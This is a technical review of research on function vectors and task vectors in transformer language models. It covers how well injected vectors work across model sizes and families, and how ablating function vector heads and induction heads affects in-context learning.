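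The favourable results of 2023 came from only a few model families. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors in 36 transformers from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They searched every layer for the best place to inject each vector and varied the strength of the function vectors. Results varied widely across families and sizes. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

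Their tasks may make the vectors look weaker than Todd and colleagues' tasks would. Eight of the eleven are translations to or from English, compared with one of the six in the 2023 averages. In the 2023 results, accuracy with the vector on English to French was low in both GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B, though still well above the baseline. A mostly translation-based set could therefore lower a model's average even if its vectors work well on other tasks.

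Even so, the results from Da Silva and colleagues make it hard to treat Llama 2 70B as typical of large models. Because they searched over layers, a badly chosen injection layer is unlikely to explain the failures. A model can have billions of parameters and learn well from examples without having a vector that works when injected.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) tests function vectors in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which appear to be the largest models anyone has tested them in. The vectors have strong effects in these newer models. On the mixed prompt that ends in "salty", for instance, the antonym vector raises the probability of "sweet" in Llama 3.1 70B from 2% to about 58%. Without the vector, the model favoured the beginning of a French word, at 49%.

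That probability can't be compared with the 83.8% accuracy of Llama 2 70B on the six tasks, because it comes from a single query in a prompt that already includes antonyms, while the accuracy is measured over many queries without examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* therefore shows that function vectors still work at around 70 billion parameters, but not whether they work better than in Llama 2.

Other recent work uses smaller models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* tests models with up to 27 billion parameters, and *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* builds function vectors in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion. Extracting and injecting function vectors requires access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers can't do either on models available only through a company's interface. Public evidence on function vectors therefore goes up to only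 about 72 billion parameters.

There also seems to be no published test of function vectors on a mixture-of-experts model, a design that many of the largest open models now use. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) describes the design but does not study function vectors. Each mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual multilayer perceptron with several parallel networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, activates only the few with the highest scores, and weights their outputs.

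A mixture-of-experts model still has attention heads, so researchers could extract a function vector in the usual way. The effect of injecting it is harder to predict. The router selects experts based on the token's current state, so adding a vector to that state could change which experts process the token. This might help if the router selects the same experts it would after real examples. But injection could fail if the selected experts are no use for the task, even though the vector carries the right information. Comparing the router's selections after injection with its selections on a prompt with examples would show which happens.

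It is also unclear how to compare mixture-of-experts models with other models by size, because they use only some of their parameters on each token. One with 70 billion parameters in total may do far less computation per token than Llama 2 70B, and nobody yet knows whether total parameters or computation per token would matter for function vectors.

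## Which tasks gain a working vector as models grow

A larger model's function vectors can do better on average across many tasks because they work on more of the tasks or because they work better on the same ones. Considering why a small model might lack a working vector for a task helps distinguish these two cases.

The simplest reason a task lacks a working vector is that the model can't do the task even with examples. Todd and colleagues extract vectors only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so for such a task there are few prompts to average over and no ability for a vector to trigger. Size helps here by making the model more capable.

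A model may also perform a task well from examples even when injecting a single vector can't transfer the task. The task information may be spread across several tokens or layers, or later layers may respond to it only when real examples are present. In either case, increasing model size helps only if larger models organise the computation differently.

The vector may instead hold only part of the task, such as the fact that the answer is a French word, or the first of two steps. A larger model usually has a wider residual stream, with room for more information, but that doesn't mean the whole task will end up at one token.

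### Thirty-four further tasks

Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J and Llama 2 70B on 34 tasks beyond their six main ones. With no examples in the prompt, injecting the function vector gives an average accuracy of 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. On prompts with shuffled answers, the averages are 80.4% and 93.0%.

Because of the filter on correct answers, Llama 2 70B doesn't lead simply by being able to answer more queries.

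The paper lists only the averages and plots the individual tasks as curves, but the averages do limit how many tasks can fail. Say that a vector works on a task if accuracy reaches 50%, and let $n$ be the number of tasks where it does. Those tasks score at most 100% and the others less than 50%, so

$$\text{average} \le \frac{n + 0.5\,(34 - n)}{34}$$

For Llama 2 70B without examples, this means at least 17 of the 34 vectors work. GPT-J's average is too low to guarantee that any work, though up to 31 could. On shuffled prompts, at least 21 work in GPT-J and at least 30 in Llama 2 70B.

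On most of these tasks, GPT-J can reach 50% accuracy with a vector if the prompt already contains answers of the right kind. Not all of that accuracy is due to the vector. The paper gives no baseline for the 34 tasks, but on the six main tasks GPT-J got 39.1% right from shuffled prompts without a vector.

The 34 tasks are also weighted towards picking something out of the prompt, such as the one colour in a list of animals. The GPT-J plots cover 40 tasks, apparently these 34 plus the other six, and 22 of the 40 mostly involve this kind of selection. The rise in the average is therefore weaker evidence about translation or recalling facts.

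### Tasks that GPT-J lacks

Some tasks are ruled out before any vector is injected because the model can't do them well enough from few-shot prompts. Todd and colleagues measured GPT-J's few-shot accuracy on 25 tasks with answers outside the prompt, and only 18 qualified for choosing its function vector heads. In Llama 2 13B, they tested function vectors on 23 of 26 such tasks, so the larger model seems to gain several tasks simply because it can do them. They tested only 20 in Llama 2 70B, but that model is unlikely to be worse at the tasks, so they probably left some out for other reasons.

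GPT-J and Llama 2 13B both fail at a few tasks even when given examples. For instance, neither does better than chance at choosing the alphabetically first word in a list.

GPT-J can do other tasks from examples, but its vectors for them have little effect. Todd and colleagues name four such tasks: putting a word's first letter in lower case, naming an athlete's sport, giving synonyms and classifying a text's sentiment as positive or negative. When they decoded the vectors into vocabulary, the top words were "basketball", "football" and "soccer" for the sport vector and "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment vector.

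These two vectors contain the range of possible answers, but that isn't enough to make GPT-J output the one that fits the query. Each vector seems to hold only part of its task. However, a complete vector that is too weak would produce much the same result, because Todd and colleagues add vectors without scaling them.

### Eight list tasks in three models

Among the tasks that transform the last item of a list, we can properly count how many gain a working vector, because Todd and colleagues report the accuracy on each task in three models. Each cell below shows the percentage of correct answers with ten examples, then with the vector extracted from examples of the task, then with a vector composed from simpler tasks. Both vectors are applied to prompts without examples, and the scores cover all queries.

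| Last item's... | GPT-J (6 billion) | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25 / 2 / 7 | 53 / 26 / 17 | 67 / 43 / 47 |
| Capitalised form | 91 / 64 / 76 | 94 / 63 / 70 | 99 / 93 / 95 |
| Capital city | 32 / 15 / 60 | 86 / 73 / 37 | 81 / 91 / 94 |
| French translation | 45 / 16 / 6 | 75 / 32 / 12 | 84 / 13 / 17 |
| Past tense | 89 / 18 / 29 | 96 / 22 / 24 | 98 / 93 / 94 |
| Plural | 90 / 28 / 29 | 89 / 43 / 53 | 98 / 69 / 69 |
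| First letter, as a capital | 75 / 76 / 95 | 85 / 89 / 89 | 67 / 60 / 68 |
| Manufacturer | 35 / 30 / 41 | 47 / 44 / 60 | 49 / 34 / 34 |

If an extracted vector counts as working when it gives at least half the accuracy that ten examples give, then three tasks have a working vector in GPT-J, four in Llama 2 13B and seven in Llama 2 70B. The vectors for capitalised forms, first letters and manufacturers work in all three models. Those for capital cities work in both Llama models, those for antonyms, past tenses and plurals work only in Llama 2 70B, and those for French translation work in none of the three.

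The increase from four to seven partly reflects where the threshold is set, because antonyms and plurals narrowly miss it in Llama 2 13B, at 49% and 48% of few-shot accuracy. With a threshold of 45%, the counts are four, six and seven, from the smallest model to the largest. If a vector must instead reach 50% absolute accuracy, they are two, three and five. The count rises with model size under all three rules, but only the past-tense task goes from clear failure to clear success between 13 and 70 billion parameters.

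On the antonym task, few-shot accuracy rises from 25% in GPT-J to 67% in Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B's function vector also restores a larger share of that accuracy, about 64% compared with 8%.

All three models, however, form the past tense almost perfectly from examples, so a lack of ability can't explain why the vector gives only 18% in GPT-J and 22% in Llama 2 13B. The composed vector does little better in either model.

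GPT-J appears to have a past-tense vector, although the vector works poorly on single verbs without examples. It gives the right form only 19.7% of the time in that setting, the lowest rate of the six main tasks. Todd and colleagues also put the verb into five ordinary English sentences, and the vector did better in four of the five. It succeeded 67.2% of the time in 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', between 49% and 57% in three others, and 16% in the fifth. Without the vector, GPT-J almost never produced the past tense in any of them.

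Scoring was more lenient in these sentences because the right word could appear anywhere in five generated tokens and GPT-J received the vector again at each one. But a vector with no usable information about the past tense would still be unlikely to succeed two thirds of the time. The plural vector similarly scores 47.0% on bare words and 72 to 83% in four of the five sentences. GPT-J's vectors for these tasks seem to contain much of the needed information, but a bare prompt gives the model too little context to use it well.

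The extracted vector is less accurate in Llama 2 70B than in Llama 2 13B on three tasks, including French translation. On the first-letter task, the vector's accuracy falls from 89% to 60%, but few-shot accuracy also falls, from 85% to 67%, so most of the drop comes from the model rather than the vector. On the manufacturer task, the vector's accuracy falls from 44% to 34%, while few-shot accuracy barely changes.

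### Why translation does not improve steadily

In Llama 2 70B, French translation also shows the widest gap between few-shot accuracy and accuracy with the extracted vector. On the list version, few-shot accuracy rises from 45% in GPT-J to 84% in Llama 2 70B, while accuracy with the vector rises from 16% to 32% and then falls to 13%. The vectors for translating single words are also weak in GPT-NeoX and Llama 2 70B.

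The scoring explains some of the low figures. For "advertisement", the expected answer is "publicité", but GPT-J's vector also strongly promotes the beginnings of "annonce", a valid translation. A model that answered "annonce" would get no credit. But Llama 2 70B reaches 84% under the same scoring when given examples, so the scoring can't be the main problem.

Another possibility is that the vector in a large model mostly signals "answer in a foreign language". *Causality ≠ Invariance* provides some support for this. In its two models of about 70 billion parameters, antonym vectors from Spanish prompts increase the probability of French words almost as much as vectors from French prompts do. The prompts that receive these vectors contain English-to-French pairs, so they can indicate that the answer should be in French, which a bare English word cannot do.

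GPT-J doesn't quite fit this explanation. Its English-to-French and English-to-Spanish vectors often produce the correct language in ordinary English sentences, and the model sometimes continues in that language. One could test the explanation on Llama 2 70B, where the problem is worst, by checking which languages its wrong answers are in.

In newer models, family seems to matter more than size for translation. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* tests task vectors in the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For English to French, the task vector recovers less than half of few-shot accuracy in all three. In Gemma 3, it recovers more than half in at least one of the three sizes tested, which range from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

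### Composed vectors in larger models

In Llama 2 70B, vectors composed from simpler tasks work about as well as extracted ones, as expected if a task's vector is the sum of a part for choosing an item and a part for transforming it. Across the eight list tasks, their performance differs by less than three percentage points on average and by no more than eight on any task. The average difference is about 14 points in GPT-J and 13 in Llama 2 13B.

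Some of this agreement is a ceiling effect, since both vectors exceed 90% on three tasks in Llama 2 70B. But they also match on tasks where both do poorly, such as French translation and manufacturers. The largest model may therefore represent which item to use and what to do with it more separately than the smaller models do. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the vectors are alike, and Todd and colleagues do not report their similarity.

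Composition doesn't improve steadily with size either. For capital cities, the composed vector scores 60% in GPT-J, 37% in Llama 2 13B and 94% in Llama 2 70B. The extracted vector scores 73% in Llama 2 13B, so a good vector for this task can work in that model, but combining its vectors for simpler tasks doesn't produce one.

GPT-J's composed vector for capital cities performs better than a prompt with ten examples, so a model with a low few-shot score may still have the knowledge a task requires. A larger model might gain a working vector for such a task just by getting better at inferring the task from examples.

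### Tasks with more than one step

All the tasks so far have short answers, usually a single word. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tried a far wider range of 3,096 tasks based on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions paired with example answers. They had two Qwen models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each task, then tested task vectors in Llama 3 8B. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so a language model scored the outputs from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness.

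In a random subset of 1,000 tasks, the average correctness mark peaked around layer 15 but stayed below 3 at every layer. Format marks were consistently higher than correctness marks. The vectors often led the model to give the right kind of answer but not the correct one, much like the sport and sentiment vectors in GPT-J.

Task vectors did work for some tasks in Llama 3 8B. With them, the model classified "World Cup football results" as sports and turned "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water". It also translated a whole sentence about a novel into French, though it wrote "livre" (book) for "novel", whereas it wrote "roman" when given real examples.

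On other tasks, the model succeeded with examples but got nothing useful from the vector. With the vector, it repeated the words in "Banana, Pen, Shark" in different orders instead of categorising them, and copied a sentence instead of labelling its parts of speech.

Tikhonov and colleagues consider two explanations for these failures. The vector may contain everything the model needs but also too much noise, or some of the information may be elsewhere. To investigate, they gave Llama 3 8B descriptions of cars and had it write each car's colour, city and model in JSON, a format that labels every value with a field name.

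At each step of the answer, they replaced the language model's state at layer 15 with a state from the answer in the last worked example. The state from the colon before the colour led the model to write "red" for a red car, even though the example's car was green. That state therefore represents something like "now give the colour" rather than a particular colour. States from other punctuation marks had the same effect for the city, the car model and the field names.

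They then measured the effect on 100 cases. Injecting one ordinary task vector before the answer changed the average probability of the right token by at most 0.01 for any field name or value. With separate vectors for the subtasks, the average probability was between 0.42 and 0.93. The comparison favours the separate vectors, because the model receives a new one just before each scored token. But the ordinary vector had essentially no effect, so a little noise is unlikely to fully explain the result.

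This was a single model with 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might still combine the steps. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* compares different sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Six of its tasks mix different operations, such as translating one word into French and giving the antonym of the next, so "liberal, continue" becomes "libéral, stop".

In every model, the task vector from the colon before the answer supported only the first operation. The information for the next one appears at the comma that precedes it. The paper tests this by taking the state at that comma from a prompt with eight examples and using it to overwrite the matching comma's state in a prompt without examples:

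| Model | Accuracy on the next answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 24.8% |

When the state at the comma is taken from the colon before the first answer instead, accuracy is below 1% in all six models. The comma states also barely affect answers after the next one. Between 4 and 27 billion parameters, larger models show no tendency to store the whole sequence in one vector.

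The paper suggests that models form the representation of a subtask only when they need it, so a lack of room in the vector probably isn't the cause. Waiting would make sense at any size, since the model can always look back at the examples later. The paper also finds that one vector can support a longer answer in some tasks that repeat an operation or apply it to a whole list, so the limit seems to come from joining unrelated operations rather than from the length of the answer.

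Counting fails even though the answer is only one word. In two of the 14 simple tasks, the model has to count the colours or fruits in a list of three words, so the correct colour count for "snake, gold, indigo" is "two". All three Gemma 3 models improve substantially with more examples, but task vectors from prompts with 32 examples recover less than half of that accuracy. The same two tasks fail in all three Qwen3 models.

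The task of finding the position of the one colour in a list does not fail in this way, although it uses similar words and its answer is also a number. Counting may require the model to keep a running total across the list, which a vector injected at the last token can't supply. Overwriting the state could also cause failures by deleting part of the count, but function vectors are added to the state and still work poorly on counting tasks in Qwen3.

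The list of failures includes only tasks that fail at all three sizes, so it can't show which tasks gain a working vector in larger models. Two tasks on the list don't gain one in either family within this size range.

### The same task in another format

Whether a larger model has a single antonym vector also depends on how similar its antonym vectors are across kinds of prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* covers seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. Each appears in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions.

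Vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. Vectors for different relations are much closer if they come from the same type of question, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. Question type also affects the vectors more than the relation does in the other three models. Two of those have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a tenfold increase in size doesn't produce a single vector for both question types.

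Other heads in the models represent these relations in a way that depends less on format. To find them, the paper compares each head's outputs on 1,050 prompts and picks the heads whose outputs are most alike when two prompts share a relation, whatever the format. The sum of those heads' outputs is the concept vector.

Larger models don't clearly separate these heads more sharply from function vector heads. Among the top 100 heads of each kind, 28 are shared in Llama 3.1 8B and only 6 in the 70-billion-parameter version. But the larger model has five times as many heads, so less overlap would occur by chance. Two random sets of 100 would share about ten heads in the smaller model and two in the larger, so the actual overlap is roughly three times chance in both. In Qwen 2.5, the overlap is about three times chance with 7 billion parameters and more than six times chance with 72 billion.

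Concept vectors don't replace missing function vectors, because they can strengthen a relation already present in a prompt but have minimal effect on prompts without examples. So a larger model can gain an antonym vector that works for one format and still need a different one for another.

### Better vectors or more capable models

For the eight list tasks, it is possible to separate the model's own improvement from what injection adds. Accuracy with the vector equals few-shot accuracy multiplied by the share of it that the vector restores. The table shows how much each of these grows, using averages over the tasks:

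| Comparison | Accuracy with the vector | Few-shot accuracy | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J to Llama 2 13B | × 1.57 | × 1.30 | × 1.21 |
| Llama 2 13B to 70B | × 1.27 | × 1.03 | × 1.23 |
| GPT-J to Llama 2 70B | × 1.99 | × 1.33 | × 1.49 |

From GPT-J to Llama 2 13B, the model's own ability accounts for somewhat more of the gain than the share restored does. Between the two Llama models, nearly all of the gain comes from the share restored. Most of that increase comes from the past-tense task, and without it the share grows by a factor of only 1.06. The results on the 34 further tasks make it more likely that the share rises more generally, because the filter used for those tasks already removes differences in few-shot accuracy. However, those results compare GPT-J with Llama 2 70B, which differ in training data and family as well as size.

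A higher share doesn't necessarily mean a better vector. GPT-J's past-tense vector works far better in a sentence than on a bare word, so Llama 2 70B may do well partly because its later layers can use the same kind of information with less context from the prompt. Training a past-tense vector directly in GPT-J could test this. If the trained vector worked on bare words, the problem would be the extracted vector. If it also failed, GPT-J probably couldn't perform the task from any single vector at that point.

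## How far models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters rely on function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested how much models rely on their function vector heads when given real examples, which injection results can't show. They disabled heads in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 7B.

The study aimed to settle a disagreement about induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational evidence for large models. If they were right about large models, function vector heads would play only a minor part in in-context learning, however well function vectors work when injected.

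### Separating function vector heads from induction heads

To find induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that fits the induction pattern, averaged over 1,000 such sequences.

This score doesn't measure copying, and some heads attend to the right token without copying it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that in an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, two of the ten heads with the strongest induction pattern made the right token less likely.

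In seven of the 12 models, no head ranks in the top 2% on both the induction score and the function vector score. In the other five, 5 to 15% of the top induction heads are also top function vector heads. This low overlap suggests that the two kinds of heads are mostly separate, but the evidence is weak for the smallest models, which have only one to three heads in their top 2%.

The two scores are also correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads rank about as high for function vector score. Ablating the top induction heads could therefore reduce accuracy just because some of them also act as function vector heads. The problem gets worse as researchers ablate more heads, because the two sets increasingly overlap.

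Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated every ablation with what they call exclusion. When they ablate induction heads, they skip any head in the top 2% for function vectors and take the next-ranked induction head instead. When they ablate function vector heads, they skip any head in the top 2% for induction. In Llama 2 7B, for example, they disable 51 induction heads (5% of all heads) and leave the 20 strongest function vector heads intact.

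Exclusion removes only the clearest overlaps between function vector heads and induction heads. A function vector head at the 93rd percentile for induction is outside the top 2%, so it still counts as a function vector head without a strong induction score. When 20% of heads are ablated, the two sets can also share many heads that score moderately high on both measures, so results are easier to interpret when a smaller percentage is ablated.

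### Results by model size

Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of heads and measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples, using 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks. Four of the tasks test whether a model keeps track of which items in a text belong together. The main findings also held when they set head outputs to zero or replaced them with the output of another random head.

When no heads are excluded, ablating function vector heads reduces accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the difference is larger in larger models. Ablating induction heads still reduces accuracy more than ablating random heads, and the effect approaches that of ablating function vector heads as the percentage of heads ablated rises. Earlier ablation studies, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2023) on a model with 66 billion parameters, also found that induction heads matter.

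When heads that score highly on both measures are excluded, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters does little more harm than ablating random ones. Ablating function vector heads still causes a substantial loss, and the gap between the two effects widens with model size. Most of the damage from ablating induction heads in the first test therefore seems to come from the excluded heads.

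The results for Llama 2 7B fit this reading. Sparing the top 2% of the other kind of head keeps accuracy above 30%, whereas without this exclusion it falls to about 20% or lower in the worst case.

In Pythia 70M, however, the two kinds of head matter about equally. Before concluding that reliance on function vector heads grows with size, it helps to look at how well each model does before any ablation. The ranges below are approximate:

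| Model | Heads in total | Heads ablated at 20% | Accuracy before ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 10 | 10–15% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 29 | 25–30% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 77 | 40–50% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 77 | 50–60% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 205 | 50–60% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 205 | 60–70% |

Pythia 70M can't lose more than about 15 percentage points of accuracy, whichever heads are ablated. On five of the 19 tasks, including both translation tasks, it answers fewer than 4% of queries correctly, so ablation can't reveal much about them. Larger models have more accuracy to lose because they can do more of the tasks, so a gap measured in percentage points would tend to widen even if they relied on the same heads to the same degree.

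One solution is to divide the loss by the original accuracy. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does this when it ablates induction heads in models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy after ablation} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Yin and Steinhardt plot raw accuracy, so the widening gap between accuracy with and without ablation may overstate how much reliance on function vector heads grows with model size. For example, if ablation reduced a small model's accuracy from 12% to 6% and a large model's from 60% to 36%, the large model would lose four times as many percentage points but a smaller share of its accuracy (40% rather than 50%).

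Larger models have more accuracy to lose, but this can't explain the result for induction heads, because above 1 billion parameters, ablating these heads lowers accuracy little more than random ablation does. The declining importance of induction heads is therefore the more secure of the two findings about size.

The result for Pythia 70M is harder to interpret. With 1,900 prompts, the standard error of its accuracy is below one percentage point, so a difference of several points between the two kinds of head would be visible. But its function vector scores are close to zero, and its top-ranked heads may rank highest mostly by chance. The model may therefore have no real function vector heads, rather than relying on both kinds equally.

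*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) draws on a distinction between recognising the set of possible answers and learning which answer goes with which input. Ablating function vector heads could damage either ability, so a loss of accuracy does not show what the heads contributed. GPT-J's sentiment vector suggests that they carry at least information about which answers are possible.

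### Why token-loss difference gives the opposite result

Olsson and colleagues did not measure accuracy on tasks. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. They wanted a general measure of how much a model learns from context, one that did not depend on a choice of tasks. A model's loss at position $t$ is $L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which is lower when the model gives the actual token a higher probability. Yin and Steinhardt call the improvement the token-loss difference:

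$$\text{TLD} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

For example, if a model gives the right token a probability of 0.10 at position 50 and 0.15 at position 500, the difference in log probability is $\ln(0.15/0.10)$, about 0.41. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this difference over 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models.

In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads with exclusion changes the token-loss difference more than ablating function vector heads with exclusion does, although the gap narrows as models get larger. In the smallest models, ablating either kind has little more effect than ablating random heads.

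The results differ because ordinary text repeats itself. Once an unusual surname has appeared in a story, a model can complete later mentions by copying, and there is more earlier text to copy from at position 500 than at position 50. Şahin and colleagues found that for 31.7% of tokens in their training text, the same pair of neighbouring tokens had appeared earlier in the passage. An induction head can predict such tokens without using any information about the task.

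They also calculated the token-loss difference using only positions where copying would not give the right token. The difference normally rises suddenly during training, at about the time induction heads form, but with this restriction the rise disappeared. On ordinary text, then, the token-loss difference mostly reflects copying.

Olsson and colleagues' ablations in small models can therefore be valid evidence about token-loss difference without showing that induction heads drive few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues distinguished these two meanings of in-context learning, but expected token-loss difference to correlate on average with task performance. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations undermine that expectation.

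### When each kind of head appears in training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints (versions saved during training) of each Pythia model. In all seven models, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Şahin and colleagues used Pythia's training settings and processed 41.7 billion tokens in 19,900 steps, or about 2.1 million per step. At that rate, induction heads appear after about 2 billion of the 300 billion total tokens, and function vector heads after about 34 billion.

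These dates are rough because there are so few checkpoints, and function vector heads could have started to form well before step 16,000. Induction scores rise sharply and then level off or fall slightly, while function vector scores climb slowly until the end of training.

Few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads appear, long before function vector heads do. This doesn't fit well with the view that function vector heads drive in-context learning. Induction heads may contribute more to few-shot accuracy early in training than later. Some of the early gains may also come from tasks where copying helps, such as picking the first of five words.

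Individual heads also change during training. Head 17 in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B has a high induction score early, which falls as its function vector score rises. Many of the strongest function vector heads follow this pattern. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that started with high function vector scores and became induction heads.

### Two conjectures about the change

Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations. The first is that a head learns induction, which is simpler, and then develops into a function vector head, which does more for few-shot tasks. This fits the order in which the heads appear and the training history of heads like the one in Pythia 6.9B. It would also explain why ablating induction heads does so little harm in a fully trained model.

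The stepping-stone conjecture doesn't explain why some function vector heads have low induction scores throughout training. The lack of heads changing from function vector heads into induction heads is also weaker support for the conjecture than it seems. Function vector scores stay low until around step 16,000, long after induction heads have formed, so a head could hardly start as a strong function vector head and then become an induction head, whether or not one mechanism depends on the other.

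The second conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head would still perform induction, but its induction score would fall because some of its attention would go to the other mechanism. That would explain the correlation between induction and function vector scores in trained models.

Yin and Steinhardt consider this conjecture less likely, because ablating function vector heads still hurts performance when the top induction heads are left out of the ablation. If the combination were essential, ablating heads that don't also do induction should do less harm. But they leave out only the top 2% of heads by induction score, so the heads they ablate may still have fairly high induction scores. Ablating only function vector heads with average or below-average induction scores would be a more convincing test.

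To test the stepping-stone conjecture, Yin and Steinhardt suggest preventing induction heads from forming during training. Şahin and colleagues came close to doing this with a method they call Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Training normally adjusts a model to improve its prediction of every token. Under Hapax, tokens that the model could predict by copying don't count:

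$$\mathcal L_{\text{Hapax}} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $U$ is the set of positions that copying can't predict. Şahin and colleagues trained one 1-billion-parameter model with this rule and another in the ordinary way, using the same starting weights and text for both.

By step 5,000, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model. A third model, which ignored the same number of positions chosen at random, scored 93.5%. The drop in copying therefore comes from which tokens Hapax leaves out, rather than from training on fewer of them. Only one of the Hapax model's 128 heads ever reached an induction score of 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. (Şahin and colleagues scale the score so that the maximum is 100%.)

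They then tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers the model has to produce itself rather than pick out of the query, such as translating words or naming capitals. Each prompt had five examples:

| Prompts | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No example shares the query's answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model scored slightly higher on standard prompts, but part of its score came from copying answers out of the examples. When no example had the same answer as the query, the Hapax model scored higher. The Hapax model still developed function vector heads and relied on them for these tasks. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed similar trends in accuracy.

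These results count against the strongest form of the stepping-stone conjecture, that function vector heads can't develop without a surge of strong induction heads first. They are compatible with a weaker form, that many function vector heads start out as induction heads in ordinary training even if they don't have to.

Hapax also didn't remove induction completely. Six of the ten heads with the strongest induction pattern in the Hapax model attend to the right token but make it less likely. Attending to the right token might be the useful first step, whether or not the head then copies it. Training also stopped at about 42 billion tokens, not long after function vector heads appear in Pythia, so the experiment can't show whether these heads would later become as strong as they do in ordinary training.

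### Training length as a rival to size

Function vector scores are still rising when Pythia's training ends, so some of the apparent effect of size could be due to training length. A small model trained for longer might rely on function vector heads as much as a large one does.

The Pythia results give some reason to doubt this. All seven models trained for the same number of steps on 300 billion tokens, which is more than 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 43 for the largest. The smallest model therefore had by far the most training for its size, yet it relies no more on function vector heads than on induction heads. Function vector heads also appear at about the same step in every Pythia model, so their timing seems to depend mostly on how much text a model has processed and little on its size.

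However, a larger model uses more computation on each token and may learn more from the same text, so comparisons within Pythia can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how much a model has learned. Comparing Pythia 6.9B with Llama 2 7B holds size nearly constant, but Llama 2 has a different design and was trained on several times as much text.

Repeating the ablations at several checkpoints of a single model would help separate the effect of size from the effect of training. If the gap between function vector heads and induction heads widened as much during training as it does between a small model and a large one, size alone would be a poor explanation for the gap. Yin and Steinhardt track scores and accuracy through training, but they report ablations only for finished models.

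Related work on other kinds of task representation confirms that training matters at a fixed size. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied checkpoints of OLMo-7B. They took the model's state just before it answered and found the ten most similar states from other prompts. If most of those prompts had the same task, they counted the task as correctly identified. They call the share of correct identifications task decodability, and it measures how clearly a model's states separate tasks.

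On 12 tasks, such as finding the first noun in a sentence or applying a logical operation to binary numbers, task decodability and few-shot accuracy rose together over OLMo-7B's training. Both rose gradually, much like the function vector scores in Pythia. But task decodability doesn't show which heads carry the task information, or whether injecting a vector would make the model perform the task.

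Han and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. For the binary-number tasks, adjusting only the first ten layers raised task decodability from 0.43 to 0.85 and accuracy from 26% to 90%. Adjusting only the last ten layers raised accuracy to 66% but left task decodability unchanged. Training can thus greatly improve how a model represents a task without making the model larger, although fine-tuning is much more targeted than general training on text.

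Small models trained on artificial problems show more directly how such representations form. Han and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to predict a number from 16 inputs, only four of which mattered in any one problem. The model had to work out from examples which of four possible groups of inputs was relevant. At first it treated all four groups the same way, using all 16 inputs. As its internal states for the groups moved apart, it switched to a better method that used only the four relevant inputs.

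The model learned to recognise the groups and to use that knowledge at about the same time. When Han and colleagues replaced its fifth-layer state with the average state for the wrong group, its errors increased sharply. This suggests that better vectors and a greater ability to use them may develop together, which would make it hard to tell which of the two improves as models grow.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise trains transformers from scratch on artificial problems. It reports that task vectors can form under an ordinary training loss if the input has a suitable format and the model has enough capacity. These vectors are noisy, so the paper adds a loss term that rewards the model for forming a strong vector in one place. Capacity may therefore limit whether a vector can form, and training affects how clear it becomes. Neither experiment shows how much capacity a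 language model would need to form task vectors for ordinary tasks.

### What the results mean for universality

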